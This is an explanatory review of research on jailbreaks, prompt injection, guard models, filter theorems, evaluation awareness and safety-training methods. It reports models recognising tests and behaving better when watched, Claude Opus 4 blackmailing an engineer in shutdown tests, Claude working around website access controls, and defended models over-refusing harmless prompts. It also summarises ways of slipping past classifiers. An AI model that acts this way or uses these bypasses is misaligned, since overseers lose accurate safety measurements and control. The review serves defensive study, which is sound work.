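The trend may be levelling off on this test. The five best configurations scored within 1.3 points of each other, although some took six times as long as others. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the models that searched best found the name in only 53% of the interviews. The limit now seems to be finding the right page, which may not exist for some people.

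Search is also only part of the explanation. Without it, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash named between 15% and 28% of the speakers from memory. All the speakers had a public profile, and many were journalists, filmmakers or professors, so the results don't apply to people in general. When Wen and Li used a smaller model to examine 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, only 43 matches (3.4%) passed their repeated checks. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those matches, and a stronger model might find more.

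The scores in the last column of the table reflect the models' willingness to name speakers rather than their ability. The privacy instruction reduced most of the stronger models to low scores, though Llama 4 Maverick ignored it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named none of the speakers correctly, but it found the right name in its search results for 62% of them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the instruction out.

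### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use, so developers try to make tests look real. If a model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, the test will make the model look safer than it is. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *f* in real use and at rate *g* when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of tests. If it treats the other tests like real use, the developer will measure

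measured rate = a·g + (1 − a)·f

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise (f) and 1% of those it does (g). If it recognises a tenth of the tests, the developer measures a rate of 9.1%, close to the true 10%. If it recognises nine tenths, the developer measures 1.9%, although the model is no safer. Recognition doesn't distort the measurement when f and g are equal, so evidence that models recognise tests isn't by itself evidence that they behave differently in them.

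*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger Llama, Gemma and Phi models were better at detecting tests, and that the improvement followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by the same factor. The general-purpose models it names are two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Because a power law can fit any two points, these two models alone can't show that the improvement follows one.

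When more sizes within each family are compared, a single power law doesn't fit. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Within a family, recognition of test prompts sometimes rose and then fell with size, or fell throughout.

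On current evidence, larger models often recognise tests better, but the pattern is too irregular to predict the next model's ability from its size. Part of the irregularity may arise because the signal appears at different depths in different models. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the classifier worked best at a late layer in the smaller models and an early layer in the larger ones, so a researcher who looked at only one depth could mistake this shift for a change in the signal's strength. These studies also cover open models far smaller than the ones whose tests matter most.

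*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. This single case doesn't show a trend, but it shows that a model's recognition that it is being tested can already make a test unusable.

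The evaluator could see the problem only because the model wrote about it. Manek found that the signal inside a model was consistently stronger than anything in its behaviour, and that the relation between the two varied by model family. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore tends to underestimate how often it recognises one. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning tests, the count would fall even if the model still recognised them.

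## Can a simple filter guard a model that understands more than the filter?

A developer who can't keep a capable model ignorant can still place a guard model between it and the user. The guard model has to check every message, so developers usually make it much smaller and cheaper than the model it protects. The guard model then has to judge text that the protected model can interpret more deeply.

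Suppose a quiz company runs a chat assistant that mustn't reveal that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its small guard model blocks questions about the capital of Australia. A user asks which city has a lake named after the American architect who designed the city. The guard model can't identify the architect, Walter Burley Griffin, so it lets the question through, and the larger model answers "Canberra". The company could easily catch this reply by checking replies too, but the user might ask for the answer as another riddle, which the larger model could write and the guard model couldn't solve.

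The earlier formula for a word list, h = c(1 − r)(1 − b), also works for a guard model. Of the harmful answers that would otherwise get through, let *u* be the share that the guard model can interpret, and *d* the share of these that it flags. Then b = ud, and

h = c(1 − r)(1 − ud)

Upgrading only the main model can lower u. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, half written plainly and half as riddles, and the main model never refuses. The old model answers all the plain ones and 10% of the riddles, which makes 550 harmful answers. The guard model can read only the plain ones and flags 95% of them, so 75 answers get through. A new model that solves 90% of the riddles would get 475 answers past the same guard model, because u has dropped from 0.91 to 0.53. An outdated guard model is therefore partly an ignorance-dependent safeguard, since some of its protection depends on the main model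 also failing to understand the requests that the guard model can't read.

### A theorem about fast filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no fast filter on prompts can work. In their set-up, a filter reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. The developer can train the filter on real data and by querying the model, but the filter can't look inside the model. It also has to accept nearly all harmless prompts, so it can't simply reject everything.

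The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can open it without doing a set amount of computation. Stated informally, it says that for any source G of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there are a source G′ of adversarial prompts and a model M′ such that:

1. G′ takes about as long to run as G.
2. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
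3. No prompt filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

In cryptography, "can't tell apart" means that every such filter F satisfies

|P(F accepts a prompt from G) − P(F accepts a prompt from G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. A filter that accepts 99.9% of harmless prompts will therefore accept at least 99.9% − ε of the adversarial ones, and making it stricter would block both kinds equally. The intuition is that some text reveals its meaning only after a certain amount of work, and a filter that stops sooner has nothing to go on.

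The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that any model on the market is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that flaws which look contrived can turn out to matter. In their example, attackers stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 by exploiting a flaw once thought to be theoretical.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with about as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object to such filters because someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe, and because a developer who had a trustworthy filter of that strength could use it in place of the model. But judging a text is a narrower job than writing one, and a developer might reasonably trust a model to judge texts but not to write them.

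Two further theorems cover stronger prompt filters, but only where the model cooperates with the attacker using a cryptographic key. Another covers filters on replies, including filters that run for longer than the model. Its proof relies on a particular choice of model and standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to that standard. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter on replies is easy to build when harmful replies are easy to recognise.

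"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe, because intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Its proofs support the weaker claim that no external filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model. A filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model.

### Guard models that learn surface cues

A filter with enough computing power can still learn the wrong way to recognise attacks. Developers often train defences on examples labelled as harmless or as attacks. If most of the attacks share a superficial feature, the trained model can get the labels right by detecting that feature and ignoring what the text is meant to do.

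In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in defences against *prompt injection*, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to override the developer's. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral models with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, then gave the models only harmless prompts, changing one feature at a time. In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated questions from a general knowledge exam.

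| Model | Defence | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models had apparently learned that attacks come late in a prompt, as they usually do in the training examples. For Llama 3 with StruQ, accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%.

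Single words had a similar effect. Adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while adding a comparable technical term did not. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on subjects the defence training hadn't covered.

These are all mistakes on harmless prompts, so they don't show how many attacks would get through. A model that looks for attacks near the end of a prompt would presumably miss some near the beginning, but this test didn't measure that.

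### Guard models built from capable models

Developers have responded by building guard models from fairly capable language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two guard models. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the main model's reply as it is written and can stop it partway. A written "constitution" lists the kinds of content to allow and to block, and a model generates training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples. The training also includes many harmless examples to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

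In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computing. They also found two ways around it. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text. Others got the model to reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the question, and the classifier that checked replies couldn't see the question. These attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in another, a loss of capability known as a jailbreak tax.

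Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and the reply together. In the quiz example, a guard model that saw both riddles would have a better chance of working out the answer than one that saw only the second. They built the classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to guard the much larger Opus 4. It found more attacks than their version of the 2025 system but cost 50% more to run.

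To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, so it can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. The cost of such a *cascade* is

K = k₁ + q·k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the costs of running the two classifiers on all traffic, and q is the share that the first passes to the second. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so K was about 0.43·k₂.

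Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's own activations. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. With k₁ close to zero and q at 5.5%, K is about 0.055·k₂, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

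The probe also reduces the imbalance between guard and model, because it can use whatever the main model has already worked out instead of interpreting a riddle from scratch. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't apply to the probe, since their filter has no access to the model's internals. Aziz and colleagues found signs of harm in the activations of small models even in languages where the models seldom refused, though activations won't necessarily reveal every harmful request.

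Harmful answers got past the probe alone about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks. Adding a separate classifier lowered the rate further, because the probe's and classifier's mistakes were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Saved attacks are an easy test, though, because attackers can't adjust to the new defence.

Anthropic ran a harder test with people who could adjust their attacks. It offered a bounty for attacks that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The costs are relative to the first row.

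| System | Cost | Production traffic refused | Attempts | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

If the first system added about 23% to the computing required, as the 2025 version did, the last one would add less than 1%.

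The evidence that the last system is also the safest is weaker. It had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced about four, but at the two-stage cascade's rate they would have produced fewer than two, so the result hardly distinguishes the last system from the cascade. The tests also used different main models, and Anthropic changed the bounty and the questions partway through.

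Refusals fell less than the headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests. The researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the last system refused slightly more than the two before it. These rates include any refusals that stopped real attacks, so the last system wrongly refused at most one in 2,000 queries. People who ask about biology or chemistry for their work are likely to be wrongly refused more often.

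Nobody in the bounty found a *universal jailbreak* for either of the last two systems, meaning a single attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in such detail. But experts outside the bounty found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Zhu and colleagues' study of the jailbreak tax also included an automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers in 2026.

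A small guard model can therefore stop most attacks on a larger model, at least when the guard is trained on a narrow subject, sees the whole exchange and can use the larger model's activations. But it can only stop harm that it recognises, and persistent attackers sometimes find a form that it misses.

### Hard limits in practice

A hard limit doesn't have to recognise harm. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of defence. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the developer's instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and adapting to the replies. Each reply got a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for other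 parts of the instructions.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening users' messages for attacks | 39 |
| Telling the model to keep the secrets | 49 |
| Marking users' text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Blocking replies that contain text from the instructions | Not reached in 500 |
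| All of these together | Not reached in 500 |

Short tests were misleading. The defence that repeated the security rules had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277.

Deep and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce security, because a model under attack can't be relied on to protect itself. However, the defence that failed fastest was also outside the main model. It combined fixed patterns with a classifier built from Gemini, and the attacker kept finding wordings that neither detected. The filter on replies had a much easier task because it only had to compare each reply with a known text.

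Its perfect record, over three runs of 5,000 attacks each, is also less impressive than it sounds. The filter and the leak score both looked for exact strings, so the filter blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have got past the filter without raising the score. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest adding a second check that reads for meaning. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing of this kind.)

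Without the filter on replies, the other defences together did better than expected from their separate results. Something leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.1. Revealing a single secret word for word scores 0.3, so no secret appeared that way.

Keeping secrets out of the instructions, as Deep and colleagues advise, is a better example of a hard limit. A separate program can hold the database password and carry out requests for the model.

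The program still needs limits. Suppose a shop's assistant can ask a payment program to issue refunds. If the program accepts any amount, an attacker who persuades the model can empty the shop's account without seeing the password. If it refunds only what the customer paid, and only to the card they used, the attacker gains much less by persuading the model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping, including access controls on real websites. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the share of test runs that involved such behaviour. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools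 work reliably.

### Encryption depends on problems staying hard

Many hard limits also depend on cryptography. For example, a company may encrypt its records and keep the key away from the model, or set a server to accept only commands with a valid digital signature. In widely used signature systems, anyone can see the public key, which in principle determines the matching private key, but working out the private key would take far too long with any known method. A model that could draw every possible inference would be able to work it out and sign its own commands. These limits hold only while no person or machine finds a much faster method.

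In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in some of the cryptography now used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there, and the protection had depended partly on nobody finding them. The two companies say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They don't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement which systems are affected.

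Newer designs can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also describes a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence in a cryptographic system should come from how well it survives scrutiny. She adds that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and she helped prove the theorem about filters. That theorem also depends on a cryptographic assumption, so its proof would no longer rule out a fast filter if someone found a fast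 way to open time-lock puzzles.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. They are also strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Organisations that take longer to switch may depend partly on those safeguards to keep their encryption secure.

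## Which safeguards get stronger as models understand more?

A pharmacist who learns more about drugs gets better at spotting a dangerous prescription. If a model's refusals improve in the same way, a developer loses less when ciphers and rare languages stop confusing the model, because the same progress makes its refusals stronger. But the pharmacist also wants to keep customers alive, and that motive doesn't come from knowing about drugs.

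The formula h = c(1 − r) can separate the two. Let *n* be the chance that a model recognises a harmful request as harmful, and *w* the chance that it refuses once it has. If we ignore refusals for other reasons, r = nw, so

h = c(1 − nw)

Better understanding should raise n. If w is 0.95, increasing n from 0.5 to 0.99 raises the refusal rate from 48% to 94%. If w is 0.3, the same increase raises it only from 15% to 30%. However well the model recognises harm, h can't fall below c(1 − w), so something other than understanding has to keep w high.

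### Are larger models harder to fool?

Model size is an imperfect stand-in for understanding, but researchers can vary it while keeping most other things fixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. Most of the tests used classifiers, which sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack program searched for a short string of tokens that would make the model misclassify a text it had originally classified correctly.

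Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. The main attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool about spam than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Even the smallest model classified 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so it could do the task but wasn't robust to attack.

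Howe and colleagues then tried *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to withstand attacks by training it on them. In each round they attacked the current model, added the altered texts to a pool with their correct labels, and trained the model on a mix of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computing in total because each round took more.

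Larger models also generalised better from this training. The training attacks always put the string at the end of the text. When an attack put it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected.

The attacker still had the advantage at every size. Suppose A is the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and D is what the developer spends on adversarial training. In the spam test, A grew roughly as

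A ∝ Dˢ

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, a made-up value, the developer would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance toward the developer, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually tip. That would require the trend to continue far beyond the sizes they tested.

### The cost of breaking a larger model

An attacker who can try many times may care more about how much computing an attack takes than about how often a single attempt succeeds. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computing used by attacks on chat versions of Qwen 2.5. One attack uses the model's weights to search for a string that works, another has a second model repeatedly rewrite the request, and the one that needs the least computing picks from a set of well-known jailbreak templates. The table shows the computing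 used, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Cost to reach 50% success, 0.5B model | Same, 7B model | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Same, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the weights | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Breaking the larger model took up to 20 times as much computation, but the two attacks that used less computation still broke it almost as often as they broke the smaller one. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the model's size rather than from greater resistance. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. A modern AI chip can perform even 400 trillion operations in about a second.

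Training that makes a model more useful can weaken its refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Within ten steps, the templates succeeded 50% of the time against the version trained on example replies, 67% after a further stage that taught the model which replies people prefer, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three versions had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

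Extra safety training also had mixed effects. In a version of Qwen3 4B with such training, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the search attack's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suspect that the training used only natural-language attacks. All these results depend on a small model's judgments of the replies, and the attacks did not adapt to particular defences.

### Training a model to reason over a written policy

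Ordinary refusal training shows a model many examples of good replies and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rule itself:

1. Train a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each request in a new set, put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt and have the model write its reasoning and a reply.
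3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it unaided.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a second model that can read the policy scoring the replies.

Earlier methods also used written policies, but only to decide which replies to reward. The model being trained never saw the text. With deliberative alignment, the model learns the policy's content and how to apply it, and people don't have to write the example replies.

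OpenAI reports that its o1 model, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time without refusing harmless requests more often. In one example, a user used a simple cipher to ask for help avoiding the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the cipher as an attempt to get around the policy, and refused.

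The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy, because GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers and the models differ in other ways. *Risk Under Pressure* shows why the starting model matters, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

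Letting the same model reason for longer avoids many of the problems of comparing different models. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They didn't train the models against the attacks they tested or tell the models what to expect.

In one set of tests, the models had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. In another, they had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. In both, the attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero.

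The attack's success rate sometimes rose before it fell as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues believe the model couldn't yet follow the attacker's pattern. With more reasoning it could follow the pattern, and with even more it went back to doing what the user had asked. The three imaginary models at the start of the report showed the same rise and fall, but here it comes from longer reasoning rather than a newer model.

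More reasoning helped much less with harmful requests when an attack program could rewrite them. The program often removed the stated bad intent and asked for related information that the policy might allow. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the model that graded the replies, since some replies may not have broken the policy. Longer reasoning did help against a fixed set of known jailbreaks.

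The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The attackers didn't know which level they faced. They found 20 working prompts per level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four.

| Level of reasoning | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
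| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle column probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompts tried on level 1 had all worked against a model that reasoned for longer, while those tried on level 5 had worked only against models that reasoned less.

Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs in order to follow a rule under attack. It has to tell instructions apart from data, a suitable rule has to exist, the model has to know the rule, and it has to apply the rule to cases unlike its training. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rule, so it doesn't make a vague rule clearer.

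Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. But Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whether it reasoned briefly or at length. The prompts in the first two tests stated exactly what the model should do, while the harmful requests left more to its judgment.

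### How attackers can exploit reasoning

Long reasoning can create a new weakness if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token of reasoning has at least a chance *p* of revealing something it shouldn't, then the chance of a leak within L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Suppose, for illustration, that each token a model generates has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe token is then about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When the reasoning was scored instead of the final answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

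These scores don't always translate into harm. If a model mentions a planted instruction in its reasoning but then ignores it, an attacker who wanted the model to act gains nothing. But if the reasoning contains a secret key or a dangerous recipe, an attacker who can read it already has what they wanted. Wu and colleagues add that hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it, and a model that uses tools while reasoning can do damage before it writes a final answer.

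An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini do so, while o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer can at least watch for replies that come after unusually little reasoning.

Reasoning also fails when the model misreads its input. Zaremba's team tested a version of o1 on photographs with small changes designed to make models misidentify them. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% at first to 39% with the most reasoning. They suspected that a model can't apply a rule to an input it doesn't represent properly.

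To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the models repeat that text. They then measured the attacker's distance from success. After 100 steps of the attack, this distance was 21.2 with the instruction and 13.5 without it for a model with extensive adversarial training. For a model without such training, the instruction lowered the distance from 6.4 to 2.9, and the attack had succeeded by step 300.

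Model size didn't explain the pattern in McDonald and colleagues' experiments, but a short round of adversarial training on a model's image-processing component let the model benefit more from longer reasoning. Safeguards that depend on understanding may therefore still need training on the kinds of input attackers use, much as refusing requests in Slovenian required training in more than English.

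### Teaching the reasons for rules

A model that knows only a list of rules has little guidance in situations the list doesn't cover. Anthropic has tried teaching its Claude models why some behaviour is wrong. Its main test is for *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on someone's behalf does something harmful without being told to. In the best-known version, a fictional company plans to shut the model down, and the model can prevent this by blackmailing an engineer.

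In one test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. For the training, Anthropic settled on situations quite unlike the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses agentic misalignment to examine how well safety training generalises. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026) lists some of the measured reductions in bad behaviour, from 22% to 15% and then 3% in one case, and from 65% to 19% in another. Training on different situations shouldn't have helped this much if the model had only memorised the right response to one story.

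The perfect scores are weaker evidence than the reductions. The blackmail scenario had been public since 2025, so later models may have recognised it as a test. Anthropic also changed more than one thing between Opus 4 and its successors. The Claude results make it likely that teaching reasons helps, but they don't reliably show how often a current model would misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

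OpenAI gives the purposes behind its rules a more limited role. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, opens with a statement of general aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these aims should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the Spec. A model may not use them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI doesn't want to settle moral questions that broadly.

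Longer reasoning helped least with ambiguous cases in Zaremba's tests, so stating a rule's purpose could be most useful there. For example, it's unclear whether a rule against helping people evade the police forbids explaining private browsing. A model that is given the rule's purpose can at least check whether the answer would help someone escape arrest. But an attacker can also exploit the stated purpose by inventing a situation in which breaking the rule seems to serve that purpose better than following it.

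### How current systems stand up to attack

Two benchmarks from 2026 show large differences between models that are all far more capable than those of 2023. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

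The researchers tried these on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a combination universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of these subjects. The table shows results from July 2026.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
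|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the last two models, Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak in any one subject would cost at least $14,200 to find this way, if one exists. The attacks didn't adapt to the model's replies, so an attacker who adapted them might do better. The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

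A newer model wasn't always harder to jailbreak. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 improved on biology.

Filters outside the model explain part of the ranking. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, the provider blocked every one to Claude Fable 5 before the model could reply, so we can learn little from its score about the model's own refusals. The providers of Grok and Gemini blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests to each model, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either. They blocked none of the plain explosives requests, and random search found universal explosives jailbreaks for both models.

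GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked few plain requests about chemistry and explosives, but no universal jailbreak worked in those subjects, so the protection probably came from the model's own refusals or from checks on its replies. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

The other benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), comes from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% with jailbreaks. The average increase was about 21 points for the three small models, so the average change for the five large ones was about −0.5 points.

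Attacks that didn't depend on obscure text were the most effective. Role play and ready-made templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for a reply in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, unusual characters and small changes to the wording produced unsafe replies only 12% to 15% of the time, little more than plain requests did. Maple and colleagues note that this rate could still be low partly because models failed to decode the requests.

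Models gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of plainly stated requests about violent crime, the lowest rate of any category, but the rate rose to 16.7% under attack. For requests about indiscriminate weapons, it rose from 3.7% to 17.9%. Models had learned to refuse the obvious versions of these requests, and changing how they were presented removed much of that protection.

### Three models that were safer under attack

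Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to requests worded as jailbreaks than to the same requests stated plainly. They may have detected the attempt to manipulate them and responded more cautiously, as a developer would hope from a model that understands more.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood some of the altered requests, or that the judge may not have understood some of the replies. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Llama 3.1 8B did this, refusing 99% of disguised requests whether or not they were harmful. The benchmark had no harmless requests in jailbreak form, so its results don't show whether a model judged a request soundly or only reacted to its form.

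The judge also made many mistakes when checked against human ratings, marking 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies would have reported an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown. They may differ between plain and altered requests, so the judge's errors alone could produce a small drop under attack.

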